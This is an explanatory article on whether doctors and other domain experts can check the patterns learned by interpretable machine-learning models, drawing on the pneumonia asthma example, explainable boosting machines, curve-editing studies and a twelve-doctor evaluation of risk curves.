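# Can domain experts check what a model has learned? Evaluating explanations for non-technical stakeholders

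## What it means for an expert to corroborate a model

When experts corroborate a machine-learning model, they check what it has learned rather than how often its predictions are correct. A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. For example, developers give it the records of several thousand patients, including what happened to each one, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit those records. The resulting relationships between inputs and outputs are the model's learned patterns, such as "risk rises with age" or "this texture suggests cancer". Some of these patterns are sound, but others fit the records for reasons that would mislead anyone who acted on them, as when a pneumonia model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals will seldom expose a pattern like that,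 because it holds in those records too.

A domain expert is a person who knows the subject a model works on, such as a doctor or a fraud analyst, and need not know any machine learning. An expert might be able to corroborate a pattern the model has learned. To do so, they have to read the pattern correctly and then judge that it is sound, using knowledge that did not come from the model.

Developers, hospitals, regulators and the people a decision affects all have reasons to want such checks. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) point out that these groups bring very different knowledge. Developers know the technology but little of the subject, while doctors know medicine but little of the technology. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues explain in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* that the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to make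 the output interpretable for the organisations that use them and to allow effective human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed those duties. Under the European Commission's timeline, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

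### Reading a model directly, or through an explanation

What an expert gets to look at depends on the model family, meaning a class of models with the same form. An additive model computes its output as a sum of separate functions, each of one input or of a pair:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(age, blood pressure) + …

The graph of f₁ is a risk curve that shows how much each age adds to or subtracts from the predicted risk, and a doctor can inspect it directly. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each path from top to bottom is a rule. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, few of which mean anything to a doctor on their own. The expert therefore usually sees a post hoc explanation, an account of the network's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.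 It may be a heat map over an image, a chart of how much each input contributed, or a paragraph of text.

Researchers still use terms from a decade ago to explain what "can be read directly" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished simulatability from decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. In 2026, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a comparison of model families, sorted its candidates this way and limited the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

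Decomposability matters more for expert review. A cardiologist can look at forty risk curves one at a time and say which look wrong, but won't add them all up in their head for each patient.

A model's type guarantees neither property. Lipton argued that a very deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that a model loses decomposability when its inputs are obscure, such as scores an engineer built from dozens of raw measurements. Even when an input is meaningful, its apparent effect can depend on the model's other inputs. In his example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. A doctor who rejects "vaccination raises risk" as absurd may be right about medicine and still have misread the model, because the curve shows vaccination's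 contribution to the prediction given the other terms in the sum.

### Four questions

Whether experts can check a model is really four questions, and studies often answer one and report it as another:

1. Can the expert read the explanation correctly?
2. Is the explanation faithful to the model?
3. Do experts judge the pattern sound, and do they agree with one another?
4. Does their judgement find real faults?

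**Reading.** Researchers can test this by forward simulation: they show people an explanation and an input, and ask them to predict what the model will output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did so with 200 graduates and a simulated classifier. It sorted wavy lines into two classes according to whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley, and a heat map marked the stretch. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 without. The experimenters shifted the heat map so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place, and average accuracy came out at 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, where guessing gives 50%. (The gap between the two best conditions was too uncertain to call.)

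Even with a perfect heat map, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 cases correctly. When those 23 were asked which feature the classifier used, 12 named the right one, 9 named a wrong one and 2 saw no pattern. The task was deliberately abstract so that prior knowledge could not help. Experts working in their own field may interpret heat maps more accurately, or they may see what they expect to find, and this experiment cannot show which.

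Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a second model that has learned to imitate human justifications will produce plausible text, but that text may not describe the first model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads one alongside a prediction of reoffending and mistakes it for the model's reasons.

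They also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This argument is hard to refute. A radiologist can tell whether a heat map highlights the tumour, but finding out whether the network used the tumour requires tests on the model itself, such as erasing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes.

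An explanation can also improve users' decisions without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

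Directly readable models have an advantage here, because a risk curve plotted from an additive model is part of the model's calculation. But Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Researchers once gave that label to attention, the weights some language networks use to combine information from different words, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights explain the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no simplified account of a complex model will be faithful everywhere, and they recommend that researchers report how faithful an account is and for which inputs. Where faithfulness is low, an expert's verdict on the explanation provides little evidence about the model.

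Experts draw on their own knowledge when they judge whether an explanation is coherent, meaning consistent with what they already know about the domain. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists coherence as a criterion separate from both faithfulness and ease of understanding. It also lists novelty, which is in tension with coherence because a pattern that contradicts a doctor's knowledge may be an error or a discovery.

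If several experts give verdicts, the natural next step is to count how often they agree, and the raw count flatters them. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of patterns at random. They will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read anything. Measures of inter-rater agreement correct for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

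so the two random reviewers score about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. When two researchers in the heat-map study independently classified the participants' 200 written answers, they matched on 86.5%, for a kappa of 0.745. High agreement still leaves open whether the reviewers are right, since doctors who trained on the same textbooks can share the same mistake.

As Baer and colleagues describe, a model can pick up a spurious pattern, and an explanation that reports the pattern accurately is then right about the model but wrong about the world. Expert review should be especially useful in this case, but measuring whether it helps is difficult because somebody has to know beforehand which patterns are faulty. Researchers can plant faults in a model or mix control items of known status into the review.

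### Why satisfaction ratings do not help

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than testing whether they learned from it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, measured both while teaching two chess tactics to online workers. During practice, one group got no explanation for the recommended moves, another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". On later puzzles without help, the group given useful explanations scored significantly higher than the group given empty ones (0.129 against 0.102, on a scale that combines speed and number of moves). Ratings of satisfaction and explanatory power did not differ significantly across the three groups.

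The survey had 96 respondents, so it could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, and the useful explanations did not do significantly better than no explanation. But other studies found a similar pattern. *Beyond Satisfaction* reported in 2025 that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test performance. In the heat-map experiment, 59% of participants with perfect explanations said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% and 37% in the two worst conditions, where participants' own predictions were barely better than chance.

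In *Explainability in Focus*, a report from a seminar of specialists, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) distinguish perceived understanding from actual understanding and recommend measuring both. A reader's rating of an explanation measures perceived understanding, but it cannot show that the reader understood, and it gives no information about the model's internals. A satisfied reader may never have asked whether the pattern described was true, let alone caught a false one.

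### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) draws the other common distinction, sorting evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, or a shortened version of it. It costs the most and gives the strongest evidence. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, such as forward simulation or picking the better of two explanations, which allows more participants at lower cost. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy, such as the number of inputs a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that that kind of model is understandable.

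That condition often goes unmet. Stumpf observed at the seminar that many studies of explanation methods never involve people. Another participant, Timo Speith, had counted nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications.

Results at one level of evaluation do not always hold at another. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which results on simplified prediction tasks were poor predictors of success on real tasks. The limit is stricter for corroboration. Tests with lay people can show whether a chart is legible, and a formal score can provide evidence about faithfulness, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether a pattern is sound.

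### What a flag is worth, and what it costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has learned 100 patterns, 10 of which are faulty. Experts review the patterns and flag the ones they distrust, which include 70% of the faulty patterns and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Passed | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Only 7 of the 25 flagged patterns are faulty (28%), and the reviewers pass 3 other faulty ones. Their review is still useful, because a flagged pattern is nearly three times as likely to be faulty as one picked at random, and only 4% of the passed patterns are faulty, compared with 10% of all patterns. But a developer who deleted every flagged pattern would lose 18 sound ones to remove 7 faulty ones.

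In general, if p is the share of patterns that are faulty, d the share of faulty ones that reviewers flag and a the share of sound ones that they flag, then

share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on p, the proportion of patterns that are faulty. If only 2 patterns in 100 are faulty, about one flag in fifteen from the same reviewers is right. Reducing false alarms also matters. With 10 faulty patterns again and a false-alarm rate a of 5% instead of 20%, about 61% of flags are right. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how reliable the flags are. The invented reviewers gave the correct verdict on 79 patterns, while somebody who approved all 100 unread would have been correct on 90 without catching a single faulty one.

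The price of a review follows from a simple product:

person-hours = review units × time per unit × reviewers

A review unit is the single thing an expert judges, such as a curve, a rule, a chart or a sentence. If three reviewers each spend three minutes on each of the 100 invented patterns, the review takes 15 person-hours, not counting the time to train the reviewers, settle their disagreements and follow up on the patterns they flag.

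The number of units to check depends on the form of the model and can grow quickly. An additive model with 20 inputs has 20 risk curves, plus 190 more graphs if its developers give every pair of inputs a function. A full decision tree has 32 paths at a depth of five questions and 1,024 at a depth of ten. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a scientist may have hours or days to study a model, while someone at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly. Corroboration is closer to the scientist's situation because experts can do it before anyone uses the model on a patient, but it still takes up clinicians' working hours.

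## A pneumonia risk model reviewed one feature at a time

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explained why the project had rejected its most accurate models. They also reanalyzed the project's records using a model that a doctor can inspect one curve at a time.

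The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A less accurate system in the same project learned rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

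The rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit, as planned, they would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had made them appear low-risk. The treatment is the confounder, a factor the model does not account for that produces a misleading relationship in the data.

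Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen such patterns, "statistically true in the data" but wrong for the intended use. Analyzing the records cannot correct some of them. If a hospital gives daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, its records include no patients with that disease who went without aspirin, so a model cannot learn from them what would have happened without it.

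The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could repair it in several ways, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

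### How boosted trees build the curves

The 2015 model is an additive model with some pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g turns that probability into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The constant b₀ is the baseline, each fᵢ is a risk curve, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map.

The records covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each patient had 46 inputs, from age and a history of asthma to blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The finished model had 56 terms, one for each input plus 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Although people could read it term by term, it was no less accurate on 4,352 test patients than a random forest, a collection of decision trees too large to read as a whole. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for the random forest and 0.843 for logistic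 regression.

Developers now usually call this kind of model an explainable boosting machine. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, describe how the training procedure builds one:

1. Start with the same prediction for everybody, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data.
2. Calculate the residuals, the gaps between the predictions and what happened.
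3. Fit a very small decision tree to the residuals using one input only, and add a small fraction of its output (1% in their settings) to the model.
4. Recalculate the residuals, move to the next input, and keep cycling through the inputs, up to 5,000 times.
5. Test which pairs of inputs explain most of the remaining error, and fit small two-input trees for the best pairs.
6. Shift every curve so that it averages zero over the training data, and move the difference into b₀.

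Each tree in step 4 uses a single input, so all the age trees add up to one age curve with many small steps. The shift in step 6 leaves predictions unchanged. Without it, the algorithm could raise one curve by a point and lower another by the same amount, so the heights of both would be arbitrary.

Caruana and colleagues refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients. They averaged the results and drew error bars showing how much each curve varied between resamples.

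To see how the terms combine, take an 82-year-old with asthma and a very high fever, and suppose that every other term is zero.

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a death rate of about 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Total | −1.30 |

The first three values come from the 2015 paper, and the asthma value is invented for illustration. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^1.30), or about 21%. Without the asthma term, the total is −1.00 and the probability is 27%.

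A doctor reading the curves has to remember that their heights are log-odds. An increase of one point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but it raises one patient's risk from 10% to 23% and another's from 50% to 73%.

### Going through a curve

A reviewer would look first at a curve's overall direction. In the age curve, risk is low and flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66, then climbs steeply and levels off somewhere between 85 and 90. A doctor would expect most of this, but perhaps not the levelling off. Caruana and colleagues suggest that treatment may work equally well at those ages, other illnesses may kill these patients first, or the model may have missed a real rise.

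The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Bodies do not change abruptly at a particular age, so a jump points to human behaviour or a fitting error. Many patients in the 1990s retired at about 65, which may have changed their insurance and how early they sought care. Doctors may also have treated patients over 85 differently. The error bars are fairly tight at 67 but wider at 86, so the second jump is more doubtful.

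Treatment rules can produce similar patterns. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports that predicted risk in intensive-care records dipped near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Doctors step up treatment at these thresholds, so patients just above one may do better than patients just below it.

The reviewer also has to check how many patients each part of the curve is based on. Predicted risk falls after age 100, but very few patients were over 95, and the error bars there are wide enough for a flat line to fit within them.

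Missing values can be harder to spot. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because whoever prepared the records had entered 0 for rates that were normal or that nobody had measured. 91% of patients had a 0. The model's risk curve was flat across that range, which could be mistaken for a finding about normal heart rates. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem in a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Risk dropped sharply at exactly 332, the average value, because the data's preparers had filled gaps with the average, and most of the gaps belonged to healthier patients.

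The reviewer can then keep the curve, edit part of it or remove it. Caruana and colleagues would remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered predicted risk, a pattern the 1990s project had not recognised. They again suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was the reason, and recommended investigating further before changing either term.

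These are the researchers' own readings. They thank two doctors for help with the pneumonia data and model, but report no panel of reviewers, timings or measure of agreement. They also did not test whether doctors read such curves correctly, though a later study with twelve doctors did.

The number of terms also limits the method. If each term takes three minutes to review, one person could check the 56 pneumonia terms in under three hours. The same paper describes a hospital readmission model with 4,456 terms, which would take more than 220 hours. Its developers examined only the six terms that most increased risk for each of three patients. This can explain those predictions but leaves most of the model unchecked.

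### What happens when experts edit the curves

Redrawing a curve used to require writing code. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) presented GAM Changer, a program they built that lets people select part of a curve on screen and flatten it, replace it with a straight line or force it to rise steadily. The program recalculates accuracy after each edit, shows which patients the edit affects and logs the edits so that users can undo them.

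The team tried it on the pneumonia model. A machine-learning researcher made the changes during a video call with a physician and two colleagues. They replaced the jump at age 86 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, raised the curve for patients over 100 to match slightly younger patients, and deleted the effect of asthma. The edit for patients over 100 affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000 and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients. An edit that affects so few people can barely change accuracy, so the small loss is weak evidence that the edit was right.

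With the asthma term deleted, the model treats asthmatics as average patients, although Caruana and colleagues believe asthmatics face a much higher risk than average without hospital care. Wang and colleagues call the deletion conservative and say that finding the right value would take further experiments.

A physician on the team also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician removed a peak in risk at 96 °F because nothing in physiology makes that temperature more dangerous than 95 °F. On the breathing-rate curve, the physician smoothed out the bumps but kept a plateau at moderately fast rates. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast and seldom need sepsis treatment, so a straight line would have removed useful information. A sudden rise in risk at extremely high blood pressures probably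 came from faulty readings, but the physician left it in because they judged a false alarm to be safer than a missed case.

People can agree that a curve makes sense and still disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model that rated people with very little debt as less likely to repay. Five thought the pattern made sense, because such people may have little experience borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not have changed it without asking finance experts.

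Larger edits can reduce accuracy much more. Hsiao and colleagues modelled lateral spreading, the sideways movement of liquefied ground, at 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Their model lowered its risk estimate where groundwater lay less than 0.7 metres below the surface. Engineers expect the opposite, because shallow groundwater leaves more of the soil saturated. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and the ground had spread at 2 of them, probably because of something the model had no data on, such as soil type.

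The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance from a river with shapes that fit the physics, and corrected parts of the related pair terms. Accuracy on test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits fixed 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. At one site close to a river, the shaking was strong but the ground did not move. The edited model got this site wrong, while the original got it right only because it treated strong shaking near a river as a sign of safety.

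Hsiao and colleagues consider the loss acceptable. They may be right, but their test cannot show whether they are, because the test sites come from the same earthquake and share whatever hidden factor produced the odd patterns. Sites from a different earthquake would give a fairer test. Testing the asthma edit raises the same problem, since a model that rates asthmatics as high-risk should do worse on records of asthmatics who received intensive care.

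Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, edited a model to change what it detects. They wanted to find overshooting tops, the bubbling domes that rise above the flat top of a severe storm, in satellite images. Their training labels marked storm convection in general, so they edited the model's curves to favour the domes. One curve had a spike at low brightness, which they first attributed to the domes' shadows. When they checked the images, they found that it came from small low clouds and other dark areas, so they flattened it. They also rescaled the curve for cloud texture.

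Recall, the share of labelled pixels that the model found, rose from 0.070 to 0.144, while precision, the share of its detections that matched a label, fell from 0.519 to 0.487. A skill score that compares the model with random forecasting rose from 0.119 to 0.216. Some of this gain may come from the edited model marking more pixels, 63,179 compared with the original's 28,850. The labels also mark the wrong target, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures don't measure how well either model finds overshooting tops. They found that too much fine-tuning made performance worse, and they advise against major edits based on a single image.

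Experts can also choose which terms a model includes. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, trained an additive model to imitate a neural network that decides when an offshore wind farm should cut its output. They then reduced its 15 terms to 7 that a market expert could justify. The smaller model reproduced 57% of the variation in the network's decisions, down from 61%. The average cost of imbalances rose from €0.36 to €0.63 per installed megawatt per 15-minute period, still far below the €3.22 without any control.

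One strange feature remained after the review. The controller cut output more sharply at prices between −€150 and −€200 per megawatt-hour than at even lower prices. The researchers found that the final price was more likely to end up negative in that range, possibly because of how other traders behave. An expert who deleted everything surprising would have removed a pattern with some support in the data.

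### Different algorithms draw different curves

Someone who corrects a curve assumes that its shape comes from the data and not from the algorithm used to fit it. Chang and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting additive models to ten datasets with several algorithms. On the pneumonia records, the four best kinds of model had AUCs between 0.850 and 0.853. In data on defendants in Florida, race had no effect on predicted reoffending in one model but a strong effect in another of similar accuracy.

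To test which algorithms learn the right curves, the researchers kept the real inputs, generated artificial outcomes from known curves and measured how closely each algorithm recovered those curves. They scored each algorithm on its worst result across five types of true curve, on a scale from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best. With the pneumonia inputs, the explainable boosting machine scored 40.0 and splines, the classic method of fitting smooth curves, scored 3.6. Their AUCs on the real pneumonia records were 0.853 and 0.852, so comparing accuracy would have given almost no help in choosing the algorithm that recovered the curves better.

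Splines blurred real jumps, but boosted trees produced a jump at a blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. A doctor who finds a jump at 86 should therefore check whether it reappears with another algorithm or, as Caruana and colleagues suggest, with another sample of patients.

Correlated inputs cause a deeper problem, which statisticians call concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines it as a case where some function of one input is approximately a sum of functions of the others:

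hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), summing over j ≠ i

Suppose two blood tests of kidney function always rose and fell together, and a one-unit rise in both added 0.6 to the log-odds of death. The model could assign 0.6 to the first test and nothing to the second, or 0.3 to each, or 0.9 to the first and −0.3 to the second. All three versions make identical predictions, but in the last one a worse result on the second test appears to protect the patient.

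Real inputs rarely match so perfectly, but *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) notes that when two inputs are strongly correlated, estimates of their separate contributions are highly sensitive to noise. It proposes penalising correlation between the transformed inputs during training, which makes the curves more stable but can reduce accuracy.

The fitting algorithm also influences how correlated inputs share an effect. The usual boosting machine cycles through every input in turn, which tends to spread the effect across them. Chang and colleagues built a version that always picks the most useful input next, and it showed little or no effect of race in the Florida data. They warn that such a model may have learned the racial pattern through other, correlated inputs. A flat curve for an input is therefore poor evidence that the model has no bias related to that input.

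Removing an input has side effects too. When Chang and colleagues removed sex from a model of income and retrained it, prediction error rose by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Caruana and colleagues point out that retraining can also change the remaining curves, because correlated inputs take over some of the missing effect. Deleting a finished curve without retraining leaves the others unchanged, but they may already reflect part of the same pattern. The pneumonia model also has inputs for wheezing and chronic lung disease, so anyone who deletes the asthma term should recheck those curves.

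### How certain is a curve?

Error bars from resampling, like those on the pneumonia curves, are supposed to show how much a curve would change if somebody retrained the model on new data. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, found that such intervals can be far too narrow. On artificial data with 1,000 records and 5 to 20 inputs, resampled intervals for the model's total output contained the true value only 29% to 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

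Their alternative changes the fitting. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree to a running total, whereas their method takes a running average of the trees. As training continues, the averaged model approaches a form that statisticians already understand, and they can calculate how far each curve is likely to stray from the truth:

95% interval = estimated curve ± 1.96 × standard error

On the same artificial data, intervals from the new method contained the true output about 95% of the time. The method also took less computing because it does not refit the model hundreds of times. But its intervals were roughly five to seven times as wide, and the model's errors were larger, by almost three-quarters with 20 inputs.

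The mathematics assumes that the true relationship is additive and that its curves have no sudden jumps, so it is poorly suited to the treatment thresholds that reviewers most want to find. The fastest version also assumes that the inputs barely overlap, though a second version needs only a weaker condition. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes to future work, so the mathematics does not yet apply to the pneumonia model.

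## Twelve doctors asked to approve or reject a model's risk curves

Caruana and colleagues interpreted the pneumonia curves themselves, with help from two doctors. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues showed similar curves to twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany and asked which ones a model should keep (*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, 2020). Doctors seldom have time to check an explanation for every patient, and they would not have to if they could approve a whole model in advance.

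The model used data from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to estimate the patient's risk of dying in hospital. The researchers trained it on 14,681 stays at a Boston hospital. For each of 17 measurements, such as heart rate, its inputs were the average over the 48 hours and the standard deviation, which measures how much the readings varied. Each of the 34 inputs had a risk curve. The researchers also kept 34 of the 561 possible pair functions, drawn as heat maps, so the model had 68 functions in total.

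The doctors saw eight of the model's risk functions. A machine-learning researcher and two doctors chose two of each type: curves for an average, curves for a standard deviation, heat maps of two averages, and heat maps of an average and a standard deviation. In each pair, one function agreed with medical knowledge and the other clearly contradicted it. The four contradictory functions work much like control items, although their classification rests on the opinion of the three people who chose them.

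Four of the participants had a research background, four were medical specialists, and four were residents, still training in their specialty. None had worked with this kind of model. They watched a ten-minute video about the model and its graphs, then filled in a paper questionnaire, with an interactive version of the graphs on a screen beside them.

### The questions about one curve

One graph showed how a patient's average respiratory rate changes the predicted risk. The doctors had to answer seven questions about it:

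1. What risk goes with a rate of 37.93 breaths per minute?
2. Which rate gives a risk of −0.154?
3. Are these four statements true? Risk increases above 15 breaths per minute. Risk is lowest around 20. Risk is lower at 35 than at 30. Risk is lowest when the rate is unknown.
4. Would you include this function when predicting deaths in hospital?
5. How certain are you that you understand it, on a seven-point scale?
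6. What made it easier to interpret?
7. What made it harder?

The first two questions only require looking up a value, and the researchers included them mainly to familiarise the doctors with each graph. The statements test whether a doctor has understood the curve's shape. From experience, a doctor would probably expect a patient taking 35 breaths a minute to be in more danger than one taking 30, so they would have to look at the graph to know whether the model predicts the same.

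Question 4 is the approval decision, and the questionnaire gave no criteria for it.

The questionnaire may label its units incorrectly. It gives risks in log10-odds, so a value of −0.154 would multiply the odds of death by 0.70. But the paper converts the model's baseline of −2.48 into a risk of 7.71%, which is correct only for natural logarithms, the scale used by the pneumonia model. If the curves also use natural logarithms, −0.154 multiplies the odds by 0.86. A labeling error would not affect the doctors' scores, since they only had to read numbers off the graph, but it would matter to anyone judging whether an effect was too large.

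### Most doctors could read the graphs

| | All 12 | Research background | Specialists | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values read correctly | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Statements judged correctly | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Median certainty | Certain | Certain | Certain to Slightly Uncertain | Slightly Uncertain |
| Agreement on inclusion (alpha) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.06 | −0.12 |

Most mistakes in reading values came from rounding or from reading the neighbouring step of the curve. The statements are a better test, and the doctors got about 60 of 360 wrong. Guessing would give 50%, so they would score 83% if they knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. If their errors were independent, a doctor would get all four statements about a curve right slightly less than half the time.

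The doctors did about as well on heat maps as on curves, and about as well on the contradictory functions as on the others. Their confidence poorly predicted their accuracy. Doctors with a research background were the most confident, but the specialists scored higher. With only four doctors in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand such graphs.

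### Agreement was no better than chance

Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers. For twelve, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For yes-or-no verdicts, observed disagreement is the share of same-curve pairs in which the two verdicts differ. Expected disagreement is that share among all possible pairs of verdicts, whether or not they are on the same curve. The formula in the software package *krippendorffsalpha* reduces to this when yes is coded as 1 and no as 0.

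Suppose three doctors judge four curves:

| Curve | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 |
| C | yes | no | no | 2 of 3 |
| D | no | no | no | 0 of 3 |

Observed disagreement is 4/12, or 0.33. The twelve verdicts are six yeses and six noes, which form 66 possible pairs. Of these, 36 pair a yes with a no, so expected disagreement is 36/66, or 0.55, and alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.55 = 0.39. Alpha has the same scale as kappa, and a negative value means that people disagree more than they would by chance.

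In Münster, alpha was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Knowing that one doctor had approved a curve gave almost no information about whether another would. Alpha was higher among doctors with a research background, at 0.21, but its interval was wide, from −0.21 to 0.52.

The paper does not report how many doctors approved each function, so we can't tell directly how often they rejected the four contradictory ones. But alpha was too low for a high success rate. If they had approved 80% of the sound functions and only 20% of the contradictory ones, alpha would have been above 0.3.

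Clinicians also disagree about other kinds of explanation. In the 2025 study *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians rated how understandable and useful three types were. No two clinicians reached a kappa of 0.4, the study's threshold for moderate agreement, for any type.

### Why the doctors disagreed

Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some tended to approve many curves and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others approved only curves that matched their medical knowledge.

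Alpha cannot confirm this. If six doctors approved all eight functions and six rejected all eight, each doctor would be consistent, yet alpha would be −0.08, close to the value expected if all twelve had tossed coins. The number of functions each doctor approved would help to tell these cases apart, but the paper does not report it.

The question may also have been too vague. Before the study, the researchers expected low agreement because they thought "include" left much room for interpretation. A doctor might decide that a curve is medically wrong but affects too few patients to matter, and vote the same way as a colleague who thinks it is right. This explanation overlaps with the one the researchers gave, since people who receive no criteria have to supply their own.

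A third possibility is that medical knowledge is not enough to determine whether such curves are sound. One heat map combined the average concentration of oxygen a patient breathed with the standard deviation of blood pH, and few doctors would have a firm expectation of how risk should vary with the two. Even an obvious oddity can be hard to interpret, like the dips in risk at blood-pressure treatment thresholds. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, a 2025 paper, uses risk curves to look for such effects. The choice of functions is evidence against this explanation, because the three colleagues had picked ones whose contradictions they considered clear. But they had discussed every function together, while the twelve doctors worked alone.

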